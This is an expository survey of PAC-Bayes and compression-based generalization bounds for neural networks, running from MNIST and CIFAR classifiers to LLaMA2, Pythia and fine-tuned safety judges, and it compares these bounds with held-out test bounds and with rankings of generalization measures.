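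They also use the certificate to choose settings, which would otherwise require a validation set. In more than 600 training runs on a tenth of MNIST, lower certificates tended to come with lower test errors. Minimizing the bound also protected against overfitting, since the posterior did not get worse when trained for up to 1,000 passes through the data.

A held-out set offers most of these advantages too. With a learned prior and a divergence close to zero, the certificate is little more than the error on held-out data plus a nearly constant penalty, so it's not surprising that it ranks settings well. A union bound makes it valid to choose the best of many settings by either method, and it adds the same penalty to both. For the 1,260 combinations in the grid that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe, the added penalty would be 7.1 nats, or about 0.1 percentage points on the best MNIST certificate.

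The gain from training on all the data was also small. On CIFAR-10, the 15-layer network had a test error of 14.13% after ordinary training on 95% of the training images, while the stochastic network in the table, which learned from all of them, had 14.63%. If the ordinary network also had an error of 14.13% on 2,500 fresh test images, its held-out bound would be about 16.0%. This is about the same as the best PAC-Bayes certificate for this architecture, 15.95%, and well below the 18.06% published for the stochastic network. The held-out bound also applies to an ordinary network with fixed weights.

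PAC-Bayes training could do better when examples are so scarce that holding out even a small test set would noticeably weaken the network, and the posterior can improve a lot on the prior by moving only a little, as in the example with two classifiers. Scarcity alone is not enough, because the held-out bound was also tighter on Spambase and Bioresponse, the two smallest datasets in the comparison. For anyone who only wants the tightest bound on a classifier's error, Dziugaite and colleagues recommend training on most of any extra data and holding out a small fraction as a test set.

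## How tight do bounds get when the network is compressed?

A prior can favor good networks without using any training data by giving more probability to networks with short descriptions. The best bounds of this kind for image classifiers limit the true error to 11.6% on MNIST and 58.2% on CIFAR-10. But they apply only to heavily compressed networks, which make more mistakes than ordinary ones.

### From a code to a bound

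In PAC-Bayes terms, the Occam bound gives a network with an L-bit code a prior probability of about 2^−L and puts the whole posterior on the one network that training and compression produce. The bound therefore covers that fixed network instead of a stochastic one. The KL divergence is L ln 2 nats, plus a small term for encoding the length. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) allows any length up to 2^72 bits, which adds 72 bits, or about 50 nats.

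Even with no training errors, the digit network would have to compress to fewer than about 40,000 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per weight, for the square-root form of the bound to fall below 50%.

The kl form allows longer codes. With no training mistakes, and leaving out a confidence term worth about 13 bits, it becomes

true error ≤ 1 − 2^(−L/n).

Compressing a network to one bit per training example gives an error bound of 50%. With 55,000 examples, the network must be compressed to about 8,300 bits for a bound of 10%, and to about 1,600 bits for a bound of 2%. With the square-root form of the bound, it would have to be compressed to about 1,600 bits for 10% and 59 bits for 2%.

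### Noise stability

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) looked for a property that makes trained networks compressible. They added random noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, and found that the noise shrank quickly as it passed through later layers.

The compression method replaces a layer's weight matrix with a short list of numbers, each measuring the matrix's overlap with a random matrix fixed in advance. Rebuilding the layer from the list introduces errors that behave like random noise, so a short list is enough if the later layers damp that noise. For VGG-19, the best earlier bound that multiplies the layers' worst-case amplification was about 10^15.

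By this measure, one of the later layers needs only about 23,000 numbers instead of 2.4 million weights. But an early layer with 590,000 weights needs about 3.5 million numbers, far more than the 50,000 training images. These counts also leave out constants and the dependence on depth. In the version for fully connected networks, those factors include 72 times the square of the depth, or about 26,000 for 19 layers. The bound is therefore vacuous, although it kept falling during training along with the test error.

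### The first bound for ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues instead compressed networks with standard tools and measured the resulting size. For example, they trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights, on MNIST. They *pruned* it by setting all but 1.5% of the weights to zero, leaving about 6,500. Then they *quantized* the remaining weights, allowing only 16 values per layer, so that four bits identify each weight's value.

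The full description takes 8.1 kilobytes. The weight values account for only about 3.2 kilobytes, and most of the rest records which weights are not zero. Adding Gaussian noise to the remaining weights saves another 1.9 kilobytes, because the description can specify them less precisely. The noise makes the network stochastic but barely affects its accuracy. The final size is 6.23 kilobytes, or about 0.85 bits per training image, and the bound is 46%.

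The ImageNet bound is for MobileNet, a network designed for phones, with 67% of its weights removed. The compressed network takes up 452 kilobytes, or 350 after the adjustment for noise. The adjusted size is about 2.2 bits for each of the 1.28 million training images. The bound on the network's true error is 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. If the network gets five guesses per image, the bound is 89%.

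The pruned network got 40% of the validation images wrong. With quantization and noise, it got 35% of the training images wrong, including two percentage points due to the noise. In *Understanding the Generalization of Deep Neural Networks through PAC-Bayes bounds*, Potapczynski, Lotfi and colleagues call both the MNIST and ImageNet bounds uninformative because they are far above the expected test errors.

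Zhou and colleagues describe what a useful bound would require. If a network with 10% training error and 30% test error on ImageNet had an effective size of 30 kilobytes, the kl form of the bound would limit its true error to about 32%.

### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the codes much shorter by restricting what training can change. Their method works as follows:

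1. Fix random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P before seeing the data. Set the weights to θ₀ + Pw and train only w, a list of d numbers. P has one row for each weight in the network, but it adds nothing to the code because a random seed fixed in advance determines it.
2. Quantize w to a few values, usually seven. Further training adjusts both the values and the assignment of numbers to them. Rounding has no useful slope, so gradient descent treats it as if it left w unchanged.
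3. Encode the result with *arithmetic coding*, which uses fewer bits for common values than for rare ones. The code also includes the list of values and how often each one occurs.
4. Add the bits needed to record choices such as d and the number of values. The full grid has 720 combinations, so this takes about ten bits.
5. Compute Catoni's bound from the training error and the code length.

For MNIST, d is 1,000. With seven values, each number takes at most 2.8 bits, and the whole code is about 3,000 bits. The code doesn't record positions, which took up much of the code for the pruned LeNet-5. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the subspace with pruning but kept the other steps, the MNIST bound rose from 11.6% to 47.9% and the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 100%.

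The table shows their published bounds, which hold with 95% confidence. The training errors are reconstructed by solving the kl form for the error that would give each data-free bound at the stated code length.

| Data | Code length | Training error (reconstructed) | Data-free bound | Bound with pretraining on other data | Bound with a prior from part of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
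| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 4% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 32% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 63% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 73% | 93.5% | not computed | 40.9% |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, so random guessing has a 99% error rate. The paper reports 94.1% for ImageNet in its text but 93.5% in its tables.

Lotfi and colleagues don't list test errors beside these bounds, but the reconstructed training errors show that compression makes the networks much less accurate. The compressed CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a third of its training images, whereas the VGG-19 of Arora and colleagues misclassified none of its training images and 7.6% of its validation images. On ImageNet, the compressed network misclassifies almost three-quarters of the training images, while the large vision transformer that Than and Phan tested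 has a test error of 20.3%. Ordinary networks have test errors of about 1% on MNIST.

A larger subspace would lower the training error but lengthen the code. Near the published CIFAR-10 values, training 1,000 more numbers adds about 2,800 bits, which raises the bound by almost four percentage points. The larger subspace therefore tightens the bound only if it lowers the training error by about as much.

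In the pretraining column, the prior is centered on a network trained on a different dataset, such as ImageNet for the two CIFAR tasks. The code then describes how the final network differs from the pretrained one, so the low bound for CIFAR-10 depends on what the network learned from ImageNet.

In the last column, the prior's center is a network trained on 50% or 80% of the training images. The best value of d was zero in every case, so the network didn't change after the prior was set. These networks aren't compressed, and their bounds are essentially held-out bounds. Lotfi and colleagues point this out and argue that only data-free bounds help explain the whole learning process.

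The data-free bounds still depend on the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, they got a bound of 100% for every subspace size they tried. Small subspaces could not fit the labels, and large ones took more bits to describe than the labels did. The bounds barely depend on the noise in SGD. Training LeNet-5 on all of MNIST at every step gave a bound of 11.2%, compared with 11.6% for SGD.

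For the convolutional design used on CIFAR-10, the best bound came from a network with slightly more weights than training images. Wider networks had longer compressed codes and worse bounds, even though larger networks tend to perform better in practice.

### Back to the original network

None of these compression bounds covers an ordinary, uncompressed network. Whenever such a network is wrong, either the compressed one is also wrong or the two disagree. Therefore,

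true error of the original ≤ true error of the compressed network + probability that they disagree.

The second term has to be small on new images. Agreement on the training images isn't enough, because both networks depend on them. One could estimate the term using new images without labels, but if those images had labels, one could test the original network on them directly.

Even with a perfect estimate of the disagreement, the bound for CIFAR-10 would be weak. If an ordinary network is wrong on about 8% of images and the compressed one on about 32%, they must disagree on at least 24%. Adding this to 58.2% gives a bound of at least 82%.

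Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, derive a bound for the original network from theory alone. To limit how much the original and compressed networks can differ on new data, they consider only pairs of networks whose outputs are close on average. These pairs form a much smaller class than the full one, whose complexity would lead back to a VC-type bound. Their concrete results assume, for example, that each weight matrix is close to one of low rank, so it can be approximated using far fewer numbers than it has entries. They show how the generalization gap depends on depth, width and sample size, up to constants.

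*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extends the bound of Arora and colleagues from the compressed network to the original one. The random matrices used for compression don't depend on the data, so for any input on which the network is stable enough, whether or not it was in the training data, compression is very unlikely to change the output much. If the original network classifies the training images with a wide enough margin, its true error is then at most a constant times Δ, where Δ is roughly the number of effective parameters divided by the number of examples.

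The earlier bound used the square root of this ratio, so the new one is better when Δ is small. But for VGG-19, just two of the early layers would make Δ about 80. The theorem therefore covers the right network but doesn't give a usable bound for it.

### Does compression imply generalization?

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, propose a measure of complexity that doesn't require compressing the weights. It uses *prequential coding*, a way of sending the training labels to someone who already has the images, the starting weights and the exact training procedure. The sender divides the labels into blocks. After decoding each block, the receiver trains a network on all the labels so far, and its predicted probabilities determine the code for the next block. The better the predictions, the shorter the code. After the last block, the receiver can train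 on all the labels to obtain the final network without being sent its weights.

The *regret* is the total length of this code minus the length the labels would have if they had been encoded with the final network's probabilities from the start. In 2018, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier argued informally that the total length contains a description of the network. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this. Averaged over training sets, the regret is at least the description length of the final weights, under a code based on how the weights would vary if the labels were redrawn for the same images.

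The proof assumes that the probability the final network assigns to the training labels is at least as high as the conditional probability of those labels given the final weights. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when the network fits the labels almost perfectly and many other sets of labels would have led to the same weights. The assumption fails if the network underfits, or if the weights determine exactly which labels it was trained on. Nobody can check the assumption directly for a real network.

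By Bayes' rule, the assumption is equivalent to the theorem's inequality for a single training set. It probably fails for deterministic training at normal numerical precision, because changing one label would usually change the weights at least slightly. The weights would then identify the labels, and the assumption would hold only if the network gave those labels a probability of exactly 1. Otherwise, the inequality fails by no more than the labels' code length under the final network, which is small if the fit is good.

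A more serious problem is that this description length can be close to zero for any network, however complicated. The code depends on the true distribution of labels, which nobody knows. If the images almost determine their labels, they also almost determine the weights that a fixed training procedure produces, which leaves little to describe.

Yang and colleagues also derive bounds on test error from the regret, but these bounds are always vacuous. They consider a pool of m + n examples, split at random into m for training and n for testing. Because their prior depends on the training images, the code must also specify the split, and each possible split gets an equal share of δ. The theorem can rule out only outcomes less likely than that share. If the network gets every test example wrong, the chance that a random split produces this outcome is at least one divided by the number of splits,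 which is larger than the share. The theorem therefore can't rule out a test error of 100%, even when the regret is zero. The version for stochastic training has the same problem.

The experiments are more encouraging. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training error, compared with 0.08 for an earlier measure of how much information the weights contain about the training data. On CIFAR-100, the regret also tracked the gap closely across 99 networks, except for three that had barely fitted their training data.

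The strong correlation is expected, though, because each block serves as a test set for the network trained on the blocks before it. The regret is the sum of the losses on these blocks minus the final training loss, so it is close to a direct measurement of the generalization gap at a series of smaller training sizes.

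## What do the bounds say about large language models?

Compression bounds prove that language models with up to 70 billion parameters predict text far better than random guessing. Most of these bounds limit only the average loss in predicting the next word in contexts taken from a fixed body of text. Newer bounds limit how often a model makes mistakes on a task, but they require that fine-tuning changed the model very little.

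A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its *loss* at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Assigning them equal probability gives a loss of 10.8 nats, or 15.6 bits, so a bound on GPT-2's loss is nonvacuous if it is below that.

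### Why text needs a different bound

The bounds for image classifiers don't apply directly to language models. A classifier's error on one image is either 0 or 1, but a language model's loss on one token can be arbitrarily large, because the model may give the correct token a probability close to zero. The tokens in a document also depend on each other, so they aren't an i.i.d. sample. Whole documents can serve as i.i.d. examples, but there are far fewer of them. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

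*Prediction smoothing* deals with the unbounded loss. It mixes the model's probability p for each token with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) · p + α/V.

Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log(V/α). With GPT-2's vocabulary and α = 0.1, this maximum is 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. With α = 0.01, it adds at most 0.014 bits, but the maximum rises to 22.3 bits. A higher maximum increases the penalty in the bound, which is proportional to the range of the loss. That range is about 19 bits with α = 0.1, compared with 1 for an error rate.

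### Documents as examples

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first nonvacuous bounds for language models by treating each document as one example, with its loss averaged over its tokens. Because the loss has a range of 19 bits, the square-root form of the Occam bound allows only a very short code for the model. For a penalty of 1.5 bits per token, the code can contain about 0.018 bits per document, or one bit for every 56 documents.

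Lotfi and colleagues got codes this short by combining the random subspace used earlier for image classifiers with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a product of rank 4 has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Their method, *SubLoRA*, restricts these numbers to a random subspace, which makes the code much shorter. People normally use LoRA to adapt a model already trained on text, but SubLoRA starts from random weights, so the code covers everything the model learns.

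The table shows their results for the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Losses are in bits per token. The top-1 error is the fraction of tokens that differ from the model's most probable guess.

| Training method | Loss on held-out text | Bound on loss | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 10.53 | 12.12 | 96.41% |
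| LoRA only | 11.21 | 13.09 | 100% |
| Random subspace only | 13.85 | 14.59 | 96.52% |
| Ordinary training | 4.35 | 70.76 | 100% |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 | 99.99% |

SubLoRA has the best bounds, but the model trained with it performs poorly. It typically assigns the correct token about one seventieth of the probability that the ordinary model does, and it often generates ungrammatical text.

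The bounds reflect the structure of language to some extent. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the one on top-1 error became vacuous. They also report that larger models have better bounds, but the evidence is weak. Four models with 354 to 849 million parameters had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, barely below the smallest model's 12.12, and the bounds on top-1 error show no trend. Limited computing power kept the researchers from tuning the larger models as thoroughly, so better bounds may be possible.

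### Tokens as examples

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds that count tokens instead of documents, which makes the sample size n roughly a thousand times larger for OpenWebText.

Fix a model and go through the text one token at a time. Before each token, the model has an expected loss, given everything that came before and the true probabilities of the next token. The actual loss may be higher or lower, but the difference is zero on average, whatever came before. A running total of such differences is a *martingale*, like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games. *Azuma's inequality* limits how far the total can drift from zero, with the same formula as for independent steps. A union bound over all models, weighted by code length, then gives

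average expected loss ≤ average loss on the text + Δ · √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where L is the code length in bits, n is the number of tokens and Δ is the range of the smoothed loss.

The left-hand side is the expected average loss when every context in the text stays fixed and only the next tokens are redrawn. As Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't cover other contexts. If each context fully determined the next token, redrawing would always give the same token, and this loss would equal the training loss even for a model that had merely memorized the text. The bound therefore rules out memorization only to the extent that text is unpredictable. Lotfi and colleagues reply that text is quite unpredictable. Using LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true distribution, they found that the next token was about as uncertain after 768 tokens of context as after 128.

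With so many more examples, the code can be much longer, so Lotfi and colleagues could take models that others had trained in the ordinary way and only had to round their weights. The table shows their bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models at 2 bits per weight, computed on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.50% |
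| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These models write fluent text, unlike the SubLoRA model. The larger ones predict the text better, but their bounds are worse. At 2 bits per weight, the penalty on top-1 error is about 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 20 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Lotfi and colleagues don't know what data Meta used to train LLaMA2, so they can't tell whether it included the Amber text. The bound is valid either way, because it holds at once for every model the code can describe. But if the training data didn't include the Amber text, that text is a test set, and a bound with no code-length term would be far tighter.

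To show that the quantity they bound matters in practice, Lotfi and colleagues estimated it for the GPT-2 models and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But GPT-2 comes in only four sizes, so almost anything that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly with accuracy. The bounds themselves get worse with size, rising from 7.61 bits for the smallest GPT-2 to 10.47 for a model six times as large.

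Comparing GPT-2 with simpler models is more informative. A table of how often each token follows another has a bound of 10.5 bits, and tables based on longer contexts have worse bounds because they are too large. GPT-2's bound is almost three bits lower than the best of these, so it certifies that the model has learned more than common token pairs.

### Using the variance of the loss

Azuma's inequality allows for the largest swings the loss could possibly make. The loss usually varies much less, and Finzi and colleagues proved an inequality that takes this into account by measuring the variation on the training text. Suppose a model has N weights, stored at b bits each, and the text has D tokens. Leaving out a negligible confidence term, the model's complexity per token is

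C = b · ln 2 · N/D,

and the bound on the average expected loss is the training loss plus

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding the weights.

Σ measures how far the loss on each token tends to be from its expected value under the model's probabilities, and √(2C) is the penalty for smoothing. The main term is now proportional to C instead of √C, the same advantage that the kl form has over the square-root form for classifiers.

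Finzi and colleagues studied *compute-optimal* models, which reach the lowest loss possible for a given amount of computation. Such models are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In their example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each weight takes 3 bits, so C is 3 × 0.69/20, or about 0.10, which they round up to 1/9.

| Term | Calculation | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | 11 × 1/9 | 1.22 |
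| Σ√C | 1/10 × 1/3 | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | 1.4 × 1/3 | 0.47 |
| Rounding the weights | typical value | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for random guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 14%, 2% and 0.002%, respectively, for the correct token. The value of 1/10 for Σ seems too low, since the curve Finzi and colleagues fitted to their measurements never falls below 0.27, but correcting it would add only about 0.1 nats to the bound.

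The bound was evaluated on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with weights rounded to 4 bits. The largest model was left out because rounding its weights broke it. The bound falls as the models grow, but only because the training loss and the two smaller terms fall. The two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), depend on the number of tokens per parameter and stay at about 2.0 nats in total.

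The gap could vanish only if the code grew more slowly than the number of weights. Finzi and colleagues looked for such a code using the regret, which Yang and colleagues later studied in image classifiers. The regret grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, but it was larger than the 4-bit code for all the Pythia models. It also only estimates how much information a model contains, without providing a code that could reproduce the model.

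### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a valid code with similar behavior. The code describes how to train the model instead of listing its weights. A *student* model learns from text it generates, and a *teacher* model, which learns from real text, selects which of the student's samples to use.

1. Fix the student's starting weights, its training procedure and a random seed in advance. These add nothing to the code.
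2. Let the student generate a numbered list of batches of text. Anyone with the same student and seed can generate the same list.
3. Compare the teacher's and the student's probabilities for these batches, and accept one by a rule that makes accepted batches follow the teacher's distribution.
4. Add the number of the accepted batch to the code.
5. Train the student on that batch and the teacher on more real text. Then return to step 2.

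The decoder recovers the student by starting from the same weights, regenerating each accepted batch from its number, and repeating the training. It doesn't require the teacher or the real text.

If the teacher and the student agree, the first batch will do, and recording it takes very few bits. If the teacher gives a batch eight times the probability that the student does, finding it takes on the order of eight tries, and recording its number takes about 3 bits. On average, each step adds about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student. Prequential coding has to record the real text, including whatever no model could predict. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, requential coding needed one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding.

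For compute-optimal language models, the requential code uses about one bit per parameter. In the formula of Finzi and colleagues, going from 4 bits per parameter to 1 lowers the two largest terms from 2.0 nats to about 0.6. Qiu and colleagues compared their bounds with an idealized baseline that stores each weight in 4 bits and assumes that rounding does no harm. The requential bounds were lower for compute-optimal models, and they tightened with scale because larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. If this continued indefinitely, the gap would shrink to zero. The trend comes from a fit to the five largest models on each dataset, none of which had more than about a billion parameters.

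In another experiment, each token was a single character of OpenWebText, so random guessing among the 96 characters has a loss of 4.6 nats. The certified gap was 0.26 nats for a compute-optimal model with 247 million parameters. With the amount of text fixed at two billion characters, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. This drop is better evidence than the small differences between the SubLoRA bounds that larger models can be simpler. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which measures complexity by the internal features a model uses, reports a bound of 14.84 bits for the smallest GPT-2, just below the 15.62 bits for random guessing.

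Nobody has written out a requential code for a large model. The number of tries in step 3 grows exponentially with the divergence, so Qiu and colleagues drew each batch directly from the teacher and added up the divergences. This is enough because the bound only requires that a code of that length exists. They prove that a real code's length would be close to this sum, and estimate that the difference is less than 1% for a model with 100 million parameters.

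The bound applies to the student, not to the teacher or any other model trained on real text. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) extend bounds of this kind to the original model by measuring disagreement on unlabeled data, and they test the method on GPT-2 as a classifier of product reviews. Being able to use unlabeled data is no advantage for next-token prediction, because text contains its own labels.

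### What a low next-token loss leaves open

Even a tight token-level bound implies little about whether a model's answers are true. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether a statement is true, and the model's loss on those tokens is 10 nats higher than it should be. This raises the average loss by only 0.01 nats, while the bound in the worked example allows 1.8 nats.

The contexts also differ, because a model writing an answer continues its own text, which does not appear in the training data. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of generated text may matter more than the loss on natural text.

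Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a bound for the original model no longer applies. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA2 have worse bounds than the original models. This means only that the chat versions are worse at predicting ordinary text, not that they are worse at conversation.

### Bounds on tasks after fine-tuning

Researchers can directly bound a model's performance on a task if fine-tuning changes the model only a little. The original weights are then part of the prior, so researchers only have to encode the change.

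*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* applies this to Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on problems whose answers a program can check. A teacher first learns the task using ordinary LoRA, and a student with far fewer trainable parameters then learns to imitate it. Because the model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to both right and wrong answers. The proof treats the random numbers behind the sampling as part of the data, so the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the weights.

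The bounds are lower limits on the student's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They are 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format, since answers in the wrong format are marked incorrect.

A held-out bound would again be tighter. The paper estimates accuracy from 4,096 of the training prompts, and even the smallest of the four datasets has 438,908 prompts. If training had left out those 4,096, the square-root formula would give a limit within 1.9 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The formula would work equally well for the more accurate teacher.

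In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound the error rate of models that judge whether another model's answer is safe. They fine-tuned five existing safety models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the largest Llama Guard 3 model, the smallest fine-tuning change has one adjustable number for each of 32 layers. Each number takes 2 bits and a common scale takes 16, for a total of 80 bits. The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, at 95% confidence.

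| Benchmark | Training examples | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |

Ordinary LoRA gave vacuous bounds on all four benchmarks. On BeaverTails, the compressed judges had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than judges fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA.

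A small test set is enough to match the method of Lamb and colleagues, which they present as a way to avoid holding out scarce data. On the two smallest benchmarks, the held-out bound became tighter than theirs at around 10% of the examples, which is about 80 on Egida. On Aegis, it took about 1%, or 290 examples.

Optimizing a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but the choice of prompt still adds to the bound's complexity term. If all 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 have equal prior probability, it adds 216 nats. A prompt that makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples would then have an error bound of about 20%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors, which can lower this penalty.

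All these task bounds require that the original model was not trained on the data used to compute the bounds, because a prior can't depend on that data. This is hard to verify, since many of the datasets are public and the developers may have trained the original models on them. If they did, the bounds are not valid.

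## Do the bounds explain why neural networks generalize?

The bounds only partly explain why neural networks generalize. A computed bound can prove that a particular network generalizes, and some bounds link this to a property of the network, such as having a short description. But they don't explain why training finds networks with that property, and the quantities in the bounds don't reliably predict which of two networks will generalize better.

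Researchers want a bound to be nonvacuous, close to the true error, and able to rank networks correctly, but a bound can have one of these properties without the others. The MNIST bound of Dziugaite and Roy is nonvacuous, but it is far above the measured error and puts their six networks in the wrong order. A quantity equal to a thousand times the generalization gap would rank networks by their gaps perfectly but would be useless as a bound. The held-out bound is close to the true error and ranks networks well, but it does not explain why they generalize.

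### Ranking ten thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large test of how well generalization measures rank networks. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three choices for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, optimizer and *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. This gave 2,187 (3⁷) combinations. Repeating the experiment and adding SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss on the training images reached about 0.01. Otherwise, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the ranking.

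For each network, they computed more than 40 measures, some taken from bounds and others from earlier experiments. They scored each measure with *Kendall's τ*, which compares networks in pairs. A pair counts +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalization gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and τ is the average over all pairs. Random guessing gives 0, and a τ of 0.5 means the measure orders three pairs out of four correctly.

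A high τ can be misleading, because a measure may reflect only one setting that affects generalization. In these experiments, a measure that identified a network's depth and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ among networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings to get a score they call Ψ. The depth measure has a Ψ of only 0.11.

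| Measure | Overall τ | τ when only depth varies | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.909 | −0.154 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.434 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | 0.526 | −0.341 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.360 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.816 | 0.398 |
| Worst-case sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.516 |
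| True gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.487 |

The last row is a benchmark that ranks the networks by their measured gaps plus noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

The spectral-norm bound did much worse than guessing. It multiplies the layers' *spectral norms*, each of which is the most that layer can stretch any input. As stated in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the penalty is proportional to this product, divided by the margin and the square root of n. If each layer can double the length of its input, ten extra layers multiply the penalty by more than a thousand. But the deeper networks in the experiment generalized better. Yi and colleagues tighten bounds of this type by letting the noise differ from weight to weight, but a tighter bound can still rank networks in the wrong order.

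More dropout usually reduces the generalization gap, but in these experiments it also increased the weight norms, so bounds based on those norms rose as generalization improved.

Measures of flatness did best. The top one is the largest change to the weights, relative to their size, that keeps the training error at or below 10% even in the worst case. Jiang and colleagues say that it beats the noisy benchmark, which is true for Ψ but not for overall τ.

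This measure is only one part of a bound, but it ranked networks better than the complete bound did. The worst-case sharpness bound also ranked them better than the PAC-Bayes bound, even though it should always be looser. A tighter bound therefore doesn't necessarily rank networks better. The PAC-Bayes bound in this comparison was also a simplified formula, because Dziugaite and Roy's kind of optimization would have taken too long for thousands of networks.

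### What the averages hid

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to judging a measure of generalization by its average error (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). Suppose a measure is always right in 90 comparisons and always wrong in ten others. Its average error is 10%, the same as that of a measure that is wrong 10% of the time in every comparison. But the ten consistent failures refute the first measure as a general theory of generalization, while the second measure's scattered errors might only reflect noise.

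They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, in about 1.6 million comparisons. Each test compared two groups of ten networks. The groups differed only in learning rate, width, depth, dataset or number of training examples, and the networks within a group differed only in their random seeds, which gave 100 pairs per test. They scored each measure by its error rate on its worst test. They excluded differences in generalization too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 tests that varied width.

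Each of the 24 measures was wrong for every pair in at least one test. This is unlikely to be due to chance. If a measure's values were unrelated to the setting, it would wrongly rank all ten networks in one group above all ten in the other in only about one of every 185,000 tests.

Judging measures by their worst case is harsh, but not all the failures were isolated. When depth varied, many measures failed in most tests. One flatness measure based on PAC-Bayes did well when networks went from three layers to four but failed completely when they went from four to five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. Most measures did correctly predict the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate.

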